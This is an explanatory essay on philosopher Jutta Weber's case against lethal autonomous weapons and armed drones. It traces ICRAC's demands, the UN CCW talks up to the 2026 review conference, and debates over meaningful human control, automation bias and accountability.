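# Jutta Weber's advocacy against lethal autonomous weapons

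## Jutta Weber, ICRAC and the campaign for a treaty

Jutta Weber is a philosopher and a scholar of science and technology studies, which examines how technology and society shape each other. According to Re-Imagine Europe's short biography, *Jutta Weber*, she is professor of media, culture and society at Paderborn University in Germany and has held visiting professorships at Uppsala, Twente and Vienna. She argues for a ban on lethal autonomous weapons, opposes armed drones for the German military, and has more recently criticized software that selects people as targets. She is also a member of the International Committee for Robot Arms Control (ICRAC), an association of scholars and technologists that began lobbying for a treaty before most governments took an interest.

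Weber's advocacy targets three different technologies, and a rule about one need not apply to the others. A lethal autonomous weapon is a weapon that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention (states still dispute the exact definition). An armed drone is an uncrewed aircraft that carries weapons. A pilot may steer it from another continent and decide on every shot, in which case it is not autonomous. A target-selection system is software that proposes people or objects to attack, while people or weapons carry out the attack.

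Weber writes about much more than weapons. Paderborn University lists 136 publications by her, including essays on care robots, self-driving cars and feminist studies of technology. In 2008 she and nine co-authors published ethical recommendations for EU policy, and in 2009 she published her own chapter on war, "Robotic Warfare, Human Rights & the Rhetorics of Ethical Machines". She then wrote a chapter on robots and targeted assassinations, published in 2010, and two German essays on combat drones, one of them subtitled in part "invisible victims and the rhetoric of precision". From about 2015 she wrote more about kill lists, databases and the network analysis that militaries use to find suspected terrorists. Her best-known text on autonomy is probably "Human-Machine Autonomies" (2016), which she wrote with Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist of technology. She then wrote about drone swarms,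 and in 2024 she and her Paderborn colleague Jens Hälterlein published an article on the limits of "meaningful human control".

Weber came to autonomous weapons from outside arms control and the law of war. According to her biography, she studies "how and for whom" human and nonhuman actors work. That question leads to the whole arrangement of people, software and institutions around a weapon, whereas a lawyer might begin with the weapon itself.

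### ICRAC and its founding demands

The roboticist Noel Sharkey, the physicist Jürgen Altmann and the philosophers Peter Asaro and Robert Sparrow founded ICRAC in 2009, the year Weber's chapter on robotic warfare appeared. They wanted governments to start discussing arms control for military robots before the robots had spread. ICRAC's *Mission Statement*, which all its members endorsed, proposed that these talks consider a ban on armed autonomous systems, limits on uncrewed systems with a "man in the loop", a ban on arming uncrewed systems with nuclear weapons, and a ban on robot space weapons.

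The "man in the loop" clause refers to a person who must approve a machine's proposed action before the machine carries it out. The armed drones of 2009 had such a person at the controls, so ICRAC's founders were considering remotely steered drones from the start. They wanted limits on these drones and a ban only on autonomous weapons.

A year later, in September 2010, experts met in Berlin for a workshop on limiting both autonomous and remotely operated weapons. In *Arms Control for Robots*, a notice from Germany's peace research foundation, the Bundesstiftung Friedensforschung, the organisers described a growing trend to arm remotely operated vehicles, with autonomous operation already under consideration. The resulting Berlin Statement again treated the two separately, calling for a ban on autonomous weapons and for limits on the number and capabilities of armed tele-operated ones. An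 excerpt in the blog post *Call to Establish an Arms Control Regime for Robots* (2010) gives the reasons: the long-term risks of these weapons outweigh their apparent short-term benefits, machines must not decide on the use of force, and at least one person must be legally accountable for every such decision. The statement represented the majority view, but ICRAC records that participants disagreed about the details and the underlying ethics and strategy, and that some could not sign because of the institutions they worked for.

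In a 2020 interview, Weber explained her opposition to armed drones for the German military. That position goes further than the demands in either text, and ICRAC members don't have to share it.

ICRAC later helped found Stop Killer Robots, the international coalition of civil society groups that campaigns for a treaty on autonomous weapons. The coalition launched in 2013, and states took up the subject at the United Nations the following year.

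### How the talks work

States took up the issue of autonomous weapons under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), which restricts weapons that cause excessive injury or strike indiscriminately. The convention provides a general framework, and its five protocols contain the rules on particular weapons. A treaty on autonomous weapons within this system would be a sixth protocol. According to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*, states held informal expert meetings in 2014, 2015 and 2016, then established a Group of Governmental Experts at the convention's 2016 review conference, which has held the formal talks since 2017.

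Despite its name, the group consists of government delegations. It can draft and recommend, but it cannot make law. The states that have joined the convention, currently 128, decide whether to open negotiations and, after negotiating, whether to adopt the resulting protocol. They act by consensus at each step, which in CCW practice means that one objecting state can block the rest. A government that opposes a treaty therefore doesn't have to defeat it in a vote, because it can let the talks continue and withhold agreement when they would produce something binding.

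A serious argument for the rule is that the states most advanced in military AI are the ones whose restraint would matter most, and a treaty they reject does not bind them. In September 2026 the Dutch chair of the expert group, Robert in den Bosch, defended the convention on roughly these grounds, as a place where states with different security outlooks and technical capabilities deal with one another directly. His remarks are in a machine-made transcript, the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. At the same meeting Russia called the CCW the best possible platform and said discussion in any other forum was counterproductive. Russia also saw no convincing case for any new restriction, so campaigners might reasonably find its endorsement unsettling.

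The record before 2026 gives their impatience some basis. The review conference of 2021 also failed to open negotiations. It left the experts to "consider proposals and elaborate, by consensus, possible measures", with ten days of meetings for 2022, which Stop Killer Robots called shockingly short of what was needed after eight years of discussion. In 2023, states gave the group a firmer assignment, to "formulate, by consensus, a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its" nature (quoted in United Nations, 2025). The experts could now write treaty-like text, but the assignment left open whether the instrument would be a treaty.

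### A ban on all, or a ban on some

Supporters of a treaty disagree about what it should prohibit. A complete ban would outlaw every weapon that meets the definition. The other proposal, usually called the two-tier approach, would prohibit some autonomous weapons and regulate the rest. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian body that watches over the Geneva Conventions and is separate from ICRAC, has promoted the two-tier version. Stop Killer Robots also supports "a two-tier approach of prohibitions and regulations", which is less sweeping than the campaign's name suggests.

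ICRAC now argues within the same framework. The clearest evidence is a speech Peter Asaro gave on its behalf in May 2025 at informal consultations of the UN General Assembly, which appears in ICRAC's *Statements* (2025). Asaro accepted that a treaty could let machines target things that are military by nature, such as military vehicles and installations, as long as people can safely supervise the machines. He ruled out letting them target people or civilian objects, including civilian objects that the law of war would allow an army to attack because the enemy is using them.

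Asaro excluded civilian objects because attacking them requires a judgement of proportionality, about how much harm to civilians is acceptable for a given military gain. He held that this judgement weighs values that are not numerical, so any number a programmer assigns to them is arbitrary. He thought training an algorithm to learn these values from data was worse, because people then abdicate their responsibility for deciding what the values are. He also argued that a machine needs a digital profile to target people, and that whoever writes the profile has in effect approved the killings before anyone has looked at the people who will die.

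An obvious objection is that tanks have crews, so a machine allowed to destroy a tank will kill people, just as a machine whose sensor picks out an infantryman will. Asaro anticipated this and answered that the tank is the threat and the attacker accepts the deaths inside, whereas killing is the purpose of a machine built to hunt people. This distinction is old in the ethics of war, and anyone who rejects it in general will not be persuaded by it here. But it gives a drafter a line that can be written down, which the phrase "autonomous weapon" alone does not.

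Seven years earlier, in August 2018, Noel Sharkey spoke for ICRAC to the expert group. He asked delegates to "get on with ridding us of these morally reprehensible weapons" and accused some states of slowing the move towards a ban while they developed the technology. Two speeches by different people are weak evidence that ICRAC formally changed its policy, but the 2025 speech plainly allows for weapons that Sharkey wanted banned.

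Sharkey's statement, which ICRAC (2018) published in full, also lists the association's main arguments. No one can guarantee that autonomous weapons will comply with the law of war. A machine cannot recognise a human being as a bearer of rights and dignity, so it cannot justify a killing. And such weapons endanger international security, because they lower the threshold for using force, interact with one another unpredictably and invite an arms race. The legal argument is the most likely to become outdated. In 2018 Sharkey said there was "absolutely no evidence" that the technology would ever be able to comply, but AI has advanced greatly since then. Russia now argues nearly the opposite, that autonomy brings large advantages which could reduce harm under humanitarian law. The moral argument doesn't depend on how good the machines are. The ICRC's legal adviser Georgia Hinds told NPR in *Killer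 robots* (2026) that a life-and-death decision by algorithm is "not something that you can fix with better technology". Anyone who argues this way has to hold to it even if the machine turns out to make fewer mistakes than the soldier.

### Weber's own part

Weber delivered none of these statements. Sharkey delivered the one in August 2018, and Asaro and Matthew Breay Bolton, a disarmament scholar at Pace University in New York, spoke for ICRAC in May 2025. ICRAC lists Weber as a member, with surveillance, the military and security as one of her areas of expertise. Her membership does not show that she wrote or approved any particular speech, so Asaro's two-tier position cannot be assumed to be hers.

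Her public role is easier to trace in Germany. Since April 2022 she has led the research network MEHUCO, whose full title translates as "Meaningful Human Control. Autonomous Weapon Systems between Regulation and Reflection". Meaningful human control is the demand that people keep substantive rather than merely formal control over the use of force. Most proposals for a treaty rely on the idea, but Weber has come to doubt that it is an adequate basis for one. The network brings together researchers from Paderborn, Bonn, Hamburg, Hannover and the Ostfalia university of applied sciences in Wolfenbüttel, in fields from robotics and computer science to law and sociology. Germany's federal research ministry funds it with about €2.25 million over a planned four years. Paderborn's sub-project deals with drone swarms.

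The funding is a state research grant rather than campaign money, but the plans went well beyond journal articles. At the launch, Paderborn University announced a documentary film, "walkshops" with politicians, and cooperation with the European Center for Constitutional and Human Rights, a legal organisation in Berlin. Weber said a central aim was to alert politicians and civil society to problems and the need for action.

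She was also careful about the word "ban". She observed that most experts and the new German government demanded one, but said it was necessary to look more closely at how they defined autonomous weapons. She argued that software already contains normative assumptions and decisions about categories, and implicitly sets out the options for its users, so the debate goes wrong when it looks for agency only in the human or only in the machine. She concluded that there are no simple answers about responsibility. This is awkward for anyone who wants a prohibition, because a prohibition needs a line between a machine's decision and a person's, and her research suggests that this line is hard to find.

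Most of the network's public events took place in 2024. In May Weber and Hälterlein held an international conference, "Imaginations of Autonomy", on humans, AI-based weapons and "responsibility at machine speed". The same month four fellows from Brazil, India, Nigeria and Zimbabwe came to Paderborn for a working meeting, part of an effort to reduce Western dominance of the debate. One of them, Ishmael Bhila, stayed on to write his doctorate with Weber. "Investigating the Kill Cloud", a conference she organised with the Disruption Network Lab, ran in Berlin from 29 November to 1 December. The public could attend in person or watch by stream, and Paderborn University (2024) advertised it by asking whether highly automated systems for recognising targets and making decisions have fatal consequences for civilians. That question covers more than autonomous weapons in the strict sense, and Weber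 has since pursued a similar one about target-selection software such as Israel's Lavender.

### The talks in 2026

The expert group's three-year mandate ended in 2026, and the campaign and the ICRC both treated that year as a deadline, as did the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, who had called for a legally binding agreement by then. The group met formally for ten days a year, and from the second session of 2024 it worked on a single "rolling text" that the chair revised as delegations argued over it.

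The 18 December 2025 version of the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025) provisionally describes a lethal autonomous weapon as a combination of weapons and technological components that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without human intervention. The ICRC's *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* (2026) describes such weapons more briefly as those that select targets and apply force to them without human intervention. Both descriptions exclude software that picks out a person but leaves the shot to a soldier, however little the soldier adds, so even complete success in Geneva would leave one of Weber's three concerns unaddressed.

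Delegations went through the text again from 2 to 6 March, in a session that Varella (2026) covered for the Women's International League for Peace and Freedom in *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 2*. In August, Guterres and the ICRC's president, Mirjana Spoljaric, issued a joint appeal renewing an earlier one "with even greater urgency" and called the November review conference the clearest available path to binding rules, according to ABC News' *UN and Red Cross step up call for international rules*. Stop Killer Robots (2026) told governments that the final session must only strengthen the text.

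The text was weakened before the group adopted its report by consensus on 4 September, a result in den Bosch called monumental. The agreed elements include a description of the weapons, an affirmation that humanitarian law applies, a requirement of human control and judgement, measures to reduce risk, and provisions on responsibility. Austria told the preparatory meeting the following week that the outcome was well below its expectations, and that a few delegations had proposed fundamental changes at the last minute and had important paragraphs deleted. Human Rights Watch, in *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026), judged the report "significantly watered down" but noted that a record number of states now supported negotiations. Twelve years after the first meeting, states had agreed for the first time on the substance of a possible instrument, but they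 did so by removing what the most reluctant among them would not accept.

The Seventh Review Conference opened in Geneva on 16 November. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed negotiations on a legally binding protocol, to finish by 2028. Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that either favoured a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one. Russia held up the first day by objecting to the agenda. The United States suggested five years of talks on optional guidelines.

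The most detailed account of what happened next is by Magnus Løvold of Lex International, a group that advocates for such a treaty. Løvold (2026) reports in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* that by Thursday evening delegations had put every operative part of the seven-state proposal in square brackets, which mark disputed wording. On Friday someone introduced the term "framework protocol", which nobody seemed able to explain. At around two on Saturday morning the draft still referred to negotiating an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions", but no longer said that it would be legally binding. Russia reportedly objected to both that phrase and the word "negotiate", and both were gone by half past three. The meetings were closed and Løvold is not a neutral observer, so his account of the drafts should be read with caution. But news organisations with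 no stake in a treaty agree on the outcome, and JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) also attributes the failure to opposition from major military powers, including the United States and Russia.

On 21 November, states adopted a mandate for the expert group to "elaborate" an instrument in 2027 and 2028. They will decide whether it becomes a binding protocol or a voluntary framework only when the drafting is finished. The seven states thus kept their end date without the obligation attached to it. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the outcome both a "significant achievement" and a glass half full or half empty, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). The ICRC (2026) regretted that the conference had not agreed on a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate.

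How much harm two more years will do depends on how far the weapons have already spread, and accounts differ. The ICRC wrote in August that autonomous weapons "are already a reality". When Weber's network began, Paderborn University cited UN reports of their use in Libya in March 2020. However, activists told ABC News that drones able to strike independently have appeared only in select instances and have not been widely rolled out. NPR says that people still control, for now and very remotely, the drones killing civilians in Ukraine, Sudan and Gaza. Some of the disagreement is probably about the definition, since a drone that a pilot flies to the target area and that then homes in by itself can count as autonomous or human-controlled.

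Løvold concludes that states serious about the matter will have to pursue it outside the CCW. The General Assembly is the most likely place, since it decides by vote and has already held consultations on autonomous weapons. A treaty made there could be stricter and come sooner, but the states that blocked the mandate in Geneva would be free to ignore it. Because some states might stay outside any treaty and use the weapons, Bolton had asked delegates in New York in May 2025 to consider who would care for the people the weapons injure.

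## Why Weber doubts that a human operator secures control

Weber thinks a human operator may control very little, even if no weapon can fire without the operator's approval. Keeping a human in the loop in this way is the usual answer to worries about autonomous weapons, but by the time a target appears on the screen, other people have chosen the data, the categories and the layout of the display. The operator can hardly see those choices, let alone undo them in the seconds available.

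The phrase "meaningful human control" was meant to rule out this kind of empty approval. Richard Moyes, who runs the British disarmament group Article 36, coined it in 2013. Three years later he and the researcher Heather Roff explained it to UN delegates in a briefing paper, *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Lethal Autonomous Weapons*. The paper assumes that force applied by a machine with no human control at all is unacceptable, and that a person who presses a fire button "without cognitive clarity or awareness" has no substantive control. Weber's argument is compatible with both premises, but she doubts that anyone can build such control into a fast weapon that runs on learning software.

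### What "autonomy" means for a person and for a machine

Her reasons go back to *Human–machine autonomies* (2016), a chapter she wrote with Lucy Suchman. Much of it concerns the word "autonomy", which philosophers and engineers use differently. In the Kantian tradition, an autonomous person is self-aware and acts on rules of their own. The engineers' sense comes from cybernetics, the study of how systems steer themselves by feedback, and it covers even a torpedo that homes in on a target. Weber has since argued that a modern weapon, though far more sophisticated than a torpedo, still works with the norms, values and categories that programmers put into it. Its layers of software may produce effects that nobody predicted and that the weapon itself doesn't intend.

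Suchman and Weber also thought the two senses had become mixed up. In the chapter's opening, which the geographer Derek Gregory reproduced in Geographical Imaginations' *Crossing the line*, they say that cybernetics and later robotics challenged the Enlightenment picture of the self-contained individual, then repeated parts of it in the design of supposedly autonomous machines. Their main example is the US Defense Department's plan for unmanned systems up to 2038.

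They take their alternative from feminist studies of technology. On this view, agency arises from the way a person and a machine work together, and neither has it alone. A drone pilot with a video feed, a list of suspects and software that highlights moving vehicles can do things that no unaided person could, but will also miss things that anyone standing in the street would notice. If an engineer changes the display, the pilot's decisions may change too. Assessing human control therefore means asking what the arrangement lets a person notice, question and stop, as well as whether a person is present.

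Suchman and Weber argued that human and machine agency are inseparable in present-day war. They saw the danger that if nobody acts alone, perhaps nobody is to blame, so they also insisted that law and politics must still mark out where human responsibility lies. In *Intervening in the 'rise' of the lethal autonomous weapon* (2015), Suchman made inseparability the reason for restoring human control. She wrote that people urgently need to bring human deliberation back into decisions about who lives and who dies precisely because they increasingly act through machines. Inseparability explains how deliberation can disappear from a killing without anyone having decided to remove it, but it doesn't show that deliberation has to come back. For that, the two rely on a separate premise from the laws of war, that some human being must be accountable for each act of killing.

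In April 2016 Suchman also addressed the UN experts under her own name, with a legal argument that should not be credited to Weber. *Situational awareness and adherence to the principle of distinction* concerns the duty to tell combatants from civilians. The law has no definition of a civilian that a programmer could turn into a recognition algorithm. The 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions essentially defines a civilian as anyone who isn't a combatant. Soldiers judge from the situation who is a civilian, but a machine's designers must specify the conditions in advance. Suchman concluded that lethal autonomous weapons cannot comply with the law and that states should prohibit them.

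Part of this argument is dated, because Suchman found no evidence of progress in giving machines the necessary awareness, and current AI models interpret scenes that nobody has reduced to rules. The argument she takes from the computer scientist David Parnas holds up better. Tests can show that a program meets its specification but not that the specification fits a battlefield, because nobody can run repeated trials under the conditions of the next war.

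Suchman was also more hopeful about control than Weber later became. She feared that autonomous weapons could make control impossible by reducing the time for judgement, but she accepted that people and machines could work as a team if the design left people enough time to judge.

### An 83 percent match

In *Meaningful human control and complex human-machine assemblages* (2024), Jens Hälterlein and Weber examined the Future Combat Air System, a project of Germany, France, Spain and Belgium. It is meant to link a new fighter jet, uncrewed aircraft and existing weapons through shared software from about 2040. A German working group, founded by a Fraunhofer research institute and Airbus, has discussed the ethics of the project since 2019. The group holds that an informed and accountable operator can keep the whole system under control. A simulator called the Ethical AI Demonstrator illustrates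 how that might look.

In one of its scenarios, remotely controlled drones search for enemy air defences. The screen shows two vehicles from above, and the software identifies one, with a probability of 83 percent, as a Pantsir-S1, a Russian air-defence vehicle. An enlarged picture has red squares around two details, labelled "cannon" and "radar". Green ticks appear beside "rules of engagement" and "signal intelligence", and the operator can click on buttons such as "Review" and "Investigate". The display is supposed to let the operator both confirm the target and understand why the software chose it.

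Suppose, for illustration, that the operator has ten seconds. That is enough to see that the object is a vehicle, that something on its roof looks like a radar, and that the camera shows no bus beside it. The operator can read the green ticks but can't examine the reports and rules behind them. With several minutes, the operator could open other images, compare them with an intelligence report, call another unit, or watch what the crew does.

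Even after an hour at the console, the operator would not know whether the training images included this vehicle under snow, or civilian lorries that carry similar machinery. Nor would the operator know why the software classifies those pixels as a radar, and as a Pantsir's radar rather than some other vehicle's. Hälterlein and Weber point out that even the code and the training data might not explain the classification, since experts themselves cannot follow in detail how a neural network reaches a result.

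The percentage is less useful than it seems. If the software is well calibrated, about one in six objects with a score of 83 percent will be something else. But its developers can check calibration only on test data, and the operator cannot know whether today's road resembles that data. Hälterlein and Weber suspect that such an exact figure makes people trust the output more because it looks objective.

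The demonstration is also easy because only two vehicles are in view. Over a busy street, the software would have to select what to highlight, and someone would have to set the threshold. If there were a hundred vehicles, ten of them real targets, a low threshold might highlight nine of the ten along with nine of the ninety others, so half of what the operator saw highlighted would be wrong. A high threshold might highlight six real targets and one false one, so the operator would not be alerted to the other four real targets. Neither setting is correct in itself, and whoever chooses it shapes the operator's decision in advance.

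People also tend to accept the output of such systems, a habit psychologists call automation bias. Hälterlein and Weber cite research linking it to the US Patriot air-defence system, which shot down a British and an American aircraft during the Iraq War. They also cite a review by Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey, who found that neither training nor explicit instructions to check the output reliably prevent the bias, and that it affects teams as well as individuals. Adding a second operator therefore does not guarantee protection against it. However, these findings describe a tendency, and some operators do overrule the machine. The findings are a better reason to distrust quick approvals than to treat all approvals as worthless.

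### The price of checking

The system exists to help an air force observe, orient, decide and act faster than its enemy. An operator could click on every button, but one who checks most of the targets thoroughly would lose most of that advantage, and one who skips the checks has to trust the software. The working group itself considers a high degree of automation unavoidable because the system would otherwise be useless against faster opponents. This strengthens the argument, since it makes it hard to promise that operators will have time to reflect.

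Weber repeated the point in December 2025 in "Kriegsmatrix", an essay for the magazine of IMI, a German organisation critical of militarisation. She wrote that the human in the loop cannot exercise qualitative control over AI-based warfare without losing the machine speed that armies want. She added that a soldier can check neither the correctness of the training data nor the "learning", or optimisation, that continues while a system is in use.

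These are different problems, and more time would solve only one of them. A soldier with ten minutes can check the target better than a soldier with ten seconds. Neither can audit a million training images, but someone else could do so before the weapon reaches the front. People also rely on many instruments they can't explain. A doctor who orders a blood test needs to know how often it is wrong and for which patients, but not how the chemistry works. So the opacity of the software matters less than whether anyone has tested it in conditions like those where it will be used.

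Weber's remark about continuing optimisation matters here because a test covers only the version tested. Her example is the German start-up Helsing, which she says installs new software every week on drones in Ukraine. She calls this trial and error, with soldiers and civilians as the guinea pigs. An update might well remove a dangerous fault, and weekly updates don't mean that a drone rewrites its own software in flight. But after each update, the operator's experience with the previous version is a poorer guide to how the drone will behave.

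The strength of the speed argument also depends on the task. A crew under missile attack has only seconds, so any serious check would delay its response too long. An air force planning to strike a building tomorrow has more time. Software might save it two days of searching and still leave an hour for approval. If the air force allows only twenty seconds, that is its choice, and a rule could forbid it.

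### Control that comes before the attack

Roff thinks many people in this debate look for control in the wrong place. In the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law's *Magnifying human confusion*, written a week after a 2024 conference on autonomous weapons in Vienna, she insisted that meaningful human control had never meant direct physical control. Nobody controls an arrow or a nuclear missile after launching it. In her view, control consists of the processes and rules by which people design weapons, authorise their use and answer for the results. She warned that a fixation on whoever presses the button leads to perverse choices, such as choosing an unguided bomb over a more accurate weapon because a human released the bomb.

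This is a good reply to anyone who thinks a button is enough, but Weber too looks beyond the operator to the people who design, train and maintain the system. She doubts that these earlier stages deliver control. Roff and Moyes listed what those stages would have to provide: predictable, reliable and transparent technology, accurate information for the user, timely human action with the possibility of intervention, and accountability. It is doubtful that the air-combat display meets these requirements, since the user should be able to question the system about its reasoning. But Roff and Moyes also allowed that when a weapon acts too fast for a person to react, another system might intervene instead, which Weber would hardly call human control.

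Nathan Wood of Hamburg University of Technology takes the idea further in *Autonomous and AI-enabled systems* (2026). He argues that people can meaningfully control a weapon if they set suitable limits beforehand, even if nobody can guide or recall it after launch. His example is an anti-tank weapon that uses radar, sound and ground vibration to tell a tank from a car, but cannot tell a tank from a bulldozer. A responsible commander who knows this will keep it away from building sites and farmland, or use it at night when farmers are at home. The commander can also restrict its range, running time and explosive charge. Within those limits, Wood says, the weapon extends the commander's will, much as a thermostat carries out the wishes of whoever set it.

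This is persuasive for tanks, and it answers much of what Hälterlein and Weber say about the operator's ten seconds, because nobody needs those seconds if the limits are good. But Wood assumes that armies act in good faith and excludes systems that keep learning in use, both of which Weber disputes in practice. Weekly updates would not defeat Wood's argument outright, but the commander would have to relearn the weapon's weaknesses after each one.

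The bigger difficulty arises when the targets are people. A tank has a characteristic engine and radar profile, but no sensor reading separates a fighter out of uniform from a farmer. Limiting where and how long a weapon operates can reduce the number of civilians nearby, but not to zero in a town. Hälterlein and Weber make a similar concession when they say their objections would carry more weight if the targets were human combatants rather than vehicles.

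### Who answers for a mistake

Hälterlein and Weber find it inappropriate to hold operators fully responsible for a fatal error, given the hidden data, the arbitrary threshold and automation bias. In her IMI essay, Weber suggests that armies may find these systems attractive partly because they delegate responsibility, so that nobody has to decide alone and anyone can point to the machine's recommendation. She offers no evidence that this drives procurement. She also writes that under the Geneva Convention every military act must be attributable to a human being. This is an interpretation, since the conventions require states to prosecute people who commit or order grave breaches, but no article states a general rule of attribution.

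Shifting blame away from the operator need not eliminate it. *Countering the humans vs AWS narrative and the inevitable accountability gaps* (2025), a reply to the legal scholar Kevin Jon Heller, starts from the premise that a wrongful strike likely results from several linked errors, both human and mechanical, and proposes accountability for the errors of the whole system. This proposal fits Suchman and Weber's account of agency well, but it is harder to apply in a criminal court, which must convict a particular person of a particular act.

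Wood would look first at whoever deployed the weapon. Someone who fires blindly into the air doesn't control where the bullets land, but still controls the gun and is guilty of using it recklessly. Likewise, a commander who sends out a system with unknown error rates is responsible for having sent it. Weber's evidence supports this argument quite well because it shows what the commander ought to have known, but it gives less support to the idea that no one is responsible when a machine is involved.

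### Does her doubt support a ban?

Meaningful human control is the campaign's central demand. Weber's doubt that it can be achieved might give campaigners their best argument or undermine the standard they want weapons to meet, depending on how far her doubt extends.

If only some weapons prevent human control, the argument for a ban is simple. The use of force requires human control, so states should prohibit weapons that do not permit it. But Hälterlein and Weber conclude more broadly that, even if armies gave up the speed these systems offer, real control over AI-assisted decision-making, targeting and killing systems "does not seem feasible". Taken literally, this includes software that gives an analyst a whole day to examine one building. Human control would then no longer distinguish the weapons a treaty should forbid from those it might allow, so campaigners would have to oppose all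 such software or find a different test.

Their evidence doesn't support so broad a conclusion. Automation bias and poor thresholds are more dangerous when decisions are rushed, and less dangerous with independent intelligence and thorough testing. Research outside the Paderborn group also points to a narrower conclusion. *The Limits of Meaningful Human Control of AI in the Maritime Domain* (Albrecht, Braun and colleagues, 2024) identifies technical and conceptual barriers that rule out meaningful human control in some applications at sea, but not all.

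Wood complains that some versions of the demand are a "ban in disguise". If people must directly control each attack, missile defences that armed forces have used for decades become illegal. Weber wants a ban, so she can accept that a strict standard amounts to one. The missile defences are still a problem for her position, because few governments would give them up and an incoming missile is a fairly unambiguous target.

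One response is to require different degrees of human control over different weapons. Noel Sharkey devised a scale of such control. At the highest level, a person deliberates about a target before starting an attack. At lower levels, a person approves the software's proposal or has a short time to veto it, and at the lowest, no person is involved. The legal scholar Daniele Amoroso and the philosopher Guglielmo Tamburrini adapted this scale to the debate on meaningful human control (Riebe, Schmid and Reuter 2020). They would require the strictest control by default and let states agree on exceptions. A short time to veto might then suffice for missile defence but not for an attack on people.

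This gives the demand some meaning, but Weber's objection still applies within the scale. Her operator with ten seconds falls in the middle, formally entitled to refuse but hardly able to judge. A treaty could account for this by grading what the operator is able to check. Inspectors could ask how many targets one operator handles in an hour, how long each approval takes, and how often operators refuse. The UN experts' newer wording, "context-appropriate human judgement and control", leaves room for such details but doesn't include them.

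### Swarms and "Slaughterbots"

Weber has been writing about drone swarms since 2020, at first with Goetz Herrmann. In a Universität Paderborn interview that year, *Technikforscherin Prof. Dr. Jutta Weber über die Gefahren von Kampfdrohnen*, she recalled the attack of September 2019 in which 18 armed drones and seven cruise missiles overwhelmed Saudi air defences and struck oil facilities. She asked readers to imagine autonomous or semi-autonomous swarms in use around the world. "We must work towards a ban on these technologies", she said (in German), and added that she does so through ICRAC. By her own account, people had programmed the targets in the Saudi attack beforehand, so it shows the effect of using many weapons at once more than the effect of autonomy.

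Swarms make the operator's position worse, because nobody can examine hundreds of targets at once and the drones also respond to one another. Hälterlein (2025), in *The more-than-human biopolitics of swarming*, reports widespread scepticism that armed swarms could comply with the law of war or leave people accountable. In *Artificial intelligence and the socio-technical imaginary* (2021), however, Weber questions the idea that drones can be autonomous machines free of human influence. She discusses this idea alongside "Slaughterbots", a 2017 short film that computer scientist Stuart Russell and the Future of Life Institute made to warn against autonomous weapons. In the film, tiny explosive drones use face recognition to kill members of parliament and politically active students, whom software has picked out through their social media profiles.

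Weber returned to "Slaughterbots" in 2024 and called it an important step. She argued that Hollywood's conscious, malevolent machines exaggerate what AI is and so distract people from what ordinary software can already do. The film's drones follow criteria that somebody gave them and have no will of their own. They become weapons of mass destruction because anyone who can afford it can launch as many as they like. She concluded that a ban was desperately needed, in part to free people from the fear of being tracked and attacked from above.

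She also presents such films as a way to show the loss of meaningful human control, but "Slaughterbots" is a counterexample. The killers in the film chose their victims in advance and the drones carried out that choice accurately, so by Wood's account the killers had control. A treaty that required only human control would hardly cover their attack, whereas a ban on weapons that select people by digital profile would apply directly.

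## Her case against armed drones for the German military

Humans control the drones that Weber has argued about longest in Germany, but she still opposes them. Most of her reasons would apply even if no weapon ever became autonomous.

By her own account, Weber and her colleagues on an EU robot ethics project had been pointing out the legal problems of drones since 2008. In July 2010 she discussed remote-controlled war in an interview with the weekly *Die Zeit*. A year later she published the essay "Vorratsbomben im Himmel", roughly "Bombs in reserve in the sky". The Heinrich-Böll-Stiftung, the Green party's foundation, reprinted a shortened version in *High-Tech-Kriege* in 2013.

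### "Bug splat"

Weber wrote that before firing a missile, American drone crews asked the command centre for a "bug splat", a simulation of what the blast would do at the target. US officials used the same term for a successful killing, and it is also the name of a children's video game about squashing beetles. Weber compared the term with the insults American soldiers had used for the Vietnamese. But she thought that describing drones as "precise", and therefore humane, did more damage. She argued that precision weapons kill more civilians than traditional bombing because the promise of precision helps governments justify using explosives where civilians live.

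A more precise weapon could kill more bystanders overall if commanders used it more often. Suppose a conventional bomb kills ten bystanders, so commanders approve only three such attacks a year. If a missile kills only two and commanders therefore approve thirty attacks, bystander deaths rise from thirty to sixty a year. Weber has limited evidence that something like this happened in Pakistan. She cites a count of more than 2,000 people killed by CIA drones and reports of rising civilian deaths, but neither shows how many people would have died if the CIA had had no drones.

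SWP (2013), a Berlin institute that advises the German government and parliament on foreign policy, took a kinder view of the hardware. It argued that combat drones observe closely and strike precisely, which makes it technically easier to tell lawful targets from unlawful ones and to spare civilians. Weber half agrees. She noted that a Predator's camera could read a number plate from 7,000 metres and that crews could follow a target for days, so she found it surprising that so many civilians died. Officers who can see that well should know when civilians are nearby. The military could also check the recordings of each strike against the law of war, and Weber saw no sign that it did so, at least in public. (She also mentions that the video link often delivered mediocre or poor pictures, which gives the officers something of an excuse.)

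These complaints are about the people who use the weapon, and better rules might address them. Her second German essay on combat drones, published in 2013, is titled *Automatisierte Verantwortungslosigkeit?* ("Automated irresponsibility?"). For the drones of those years, I would stress "irresponsibility" rather than "automated".

In July 2011 three Pakistani tribal elders filed a complaint against John Rizzo, who had advised on the drone programme as head of the CIA's legal department. They were able to identify a person to hold responsible. One of the elders, Kareem Khan, had lost his son and brother.

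### The interview of 2020

German politicians had been trying to arm drones since at least 2012. Weber recalls that Thomas de Maizière, the defence minister in 2013, wanted a debate, but that others held him back to keep the subject out of the election campaign. In *Wen schützen Kampfdrohnen?*, Reuter describes the coalition agreement of November 2013 as evasive. The parties rejected unlawful killings and promised to work for a ban on fully automated weapons, but they put off the question of armed drones.

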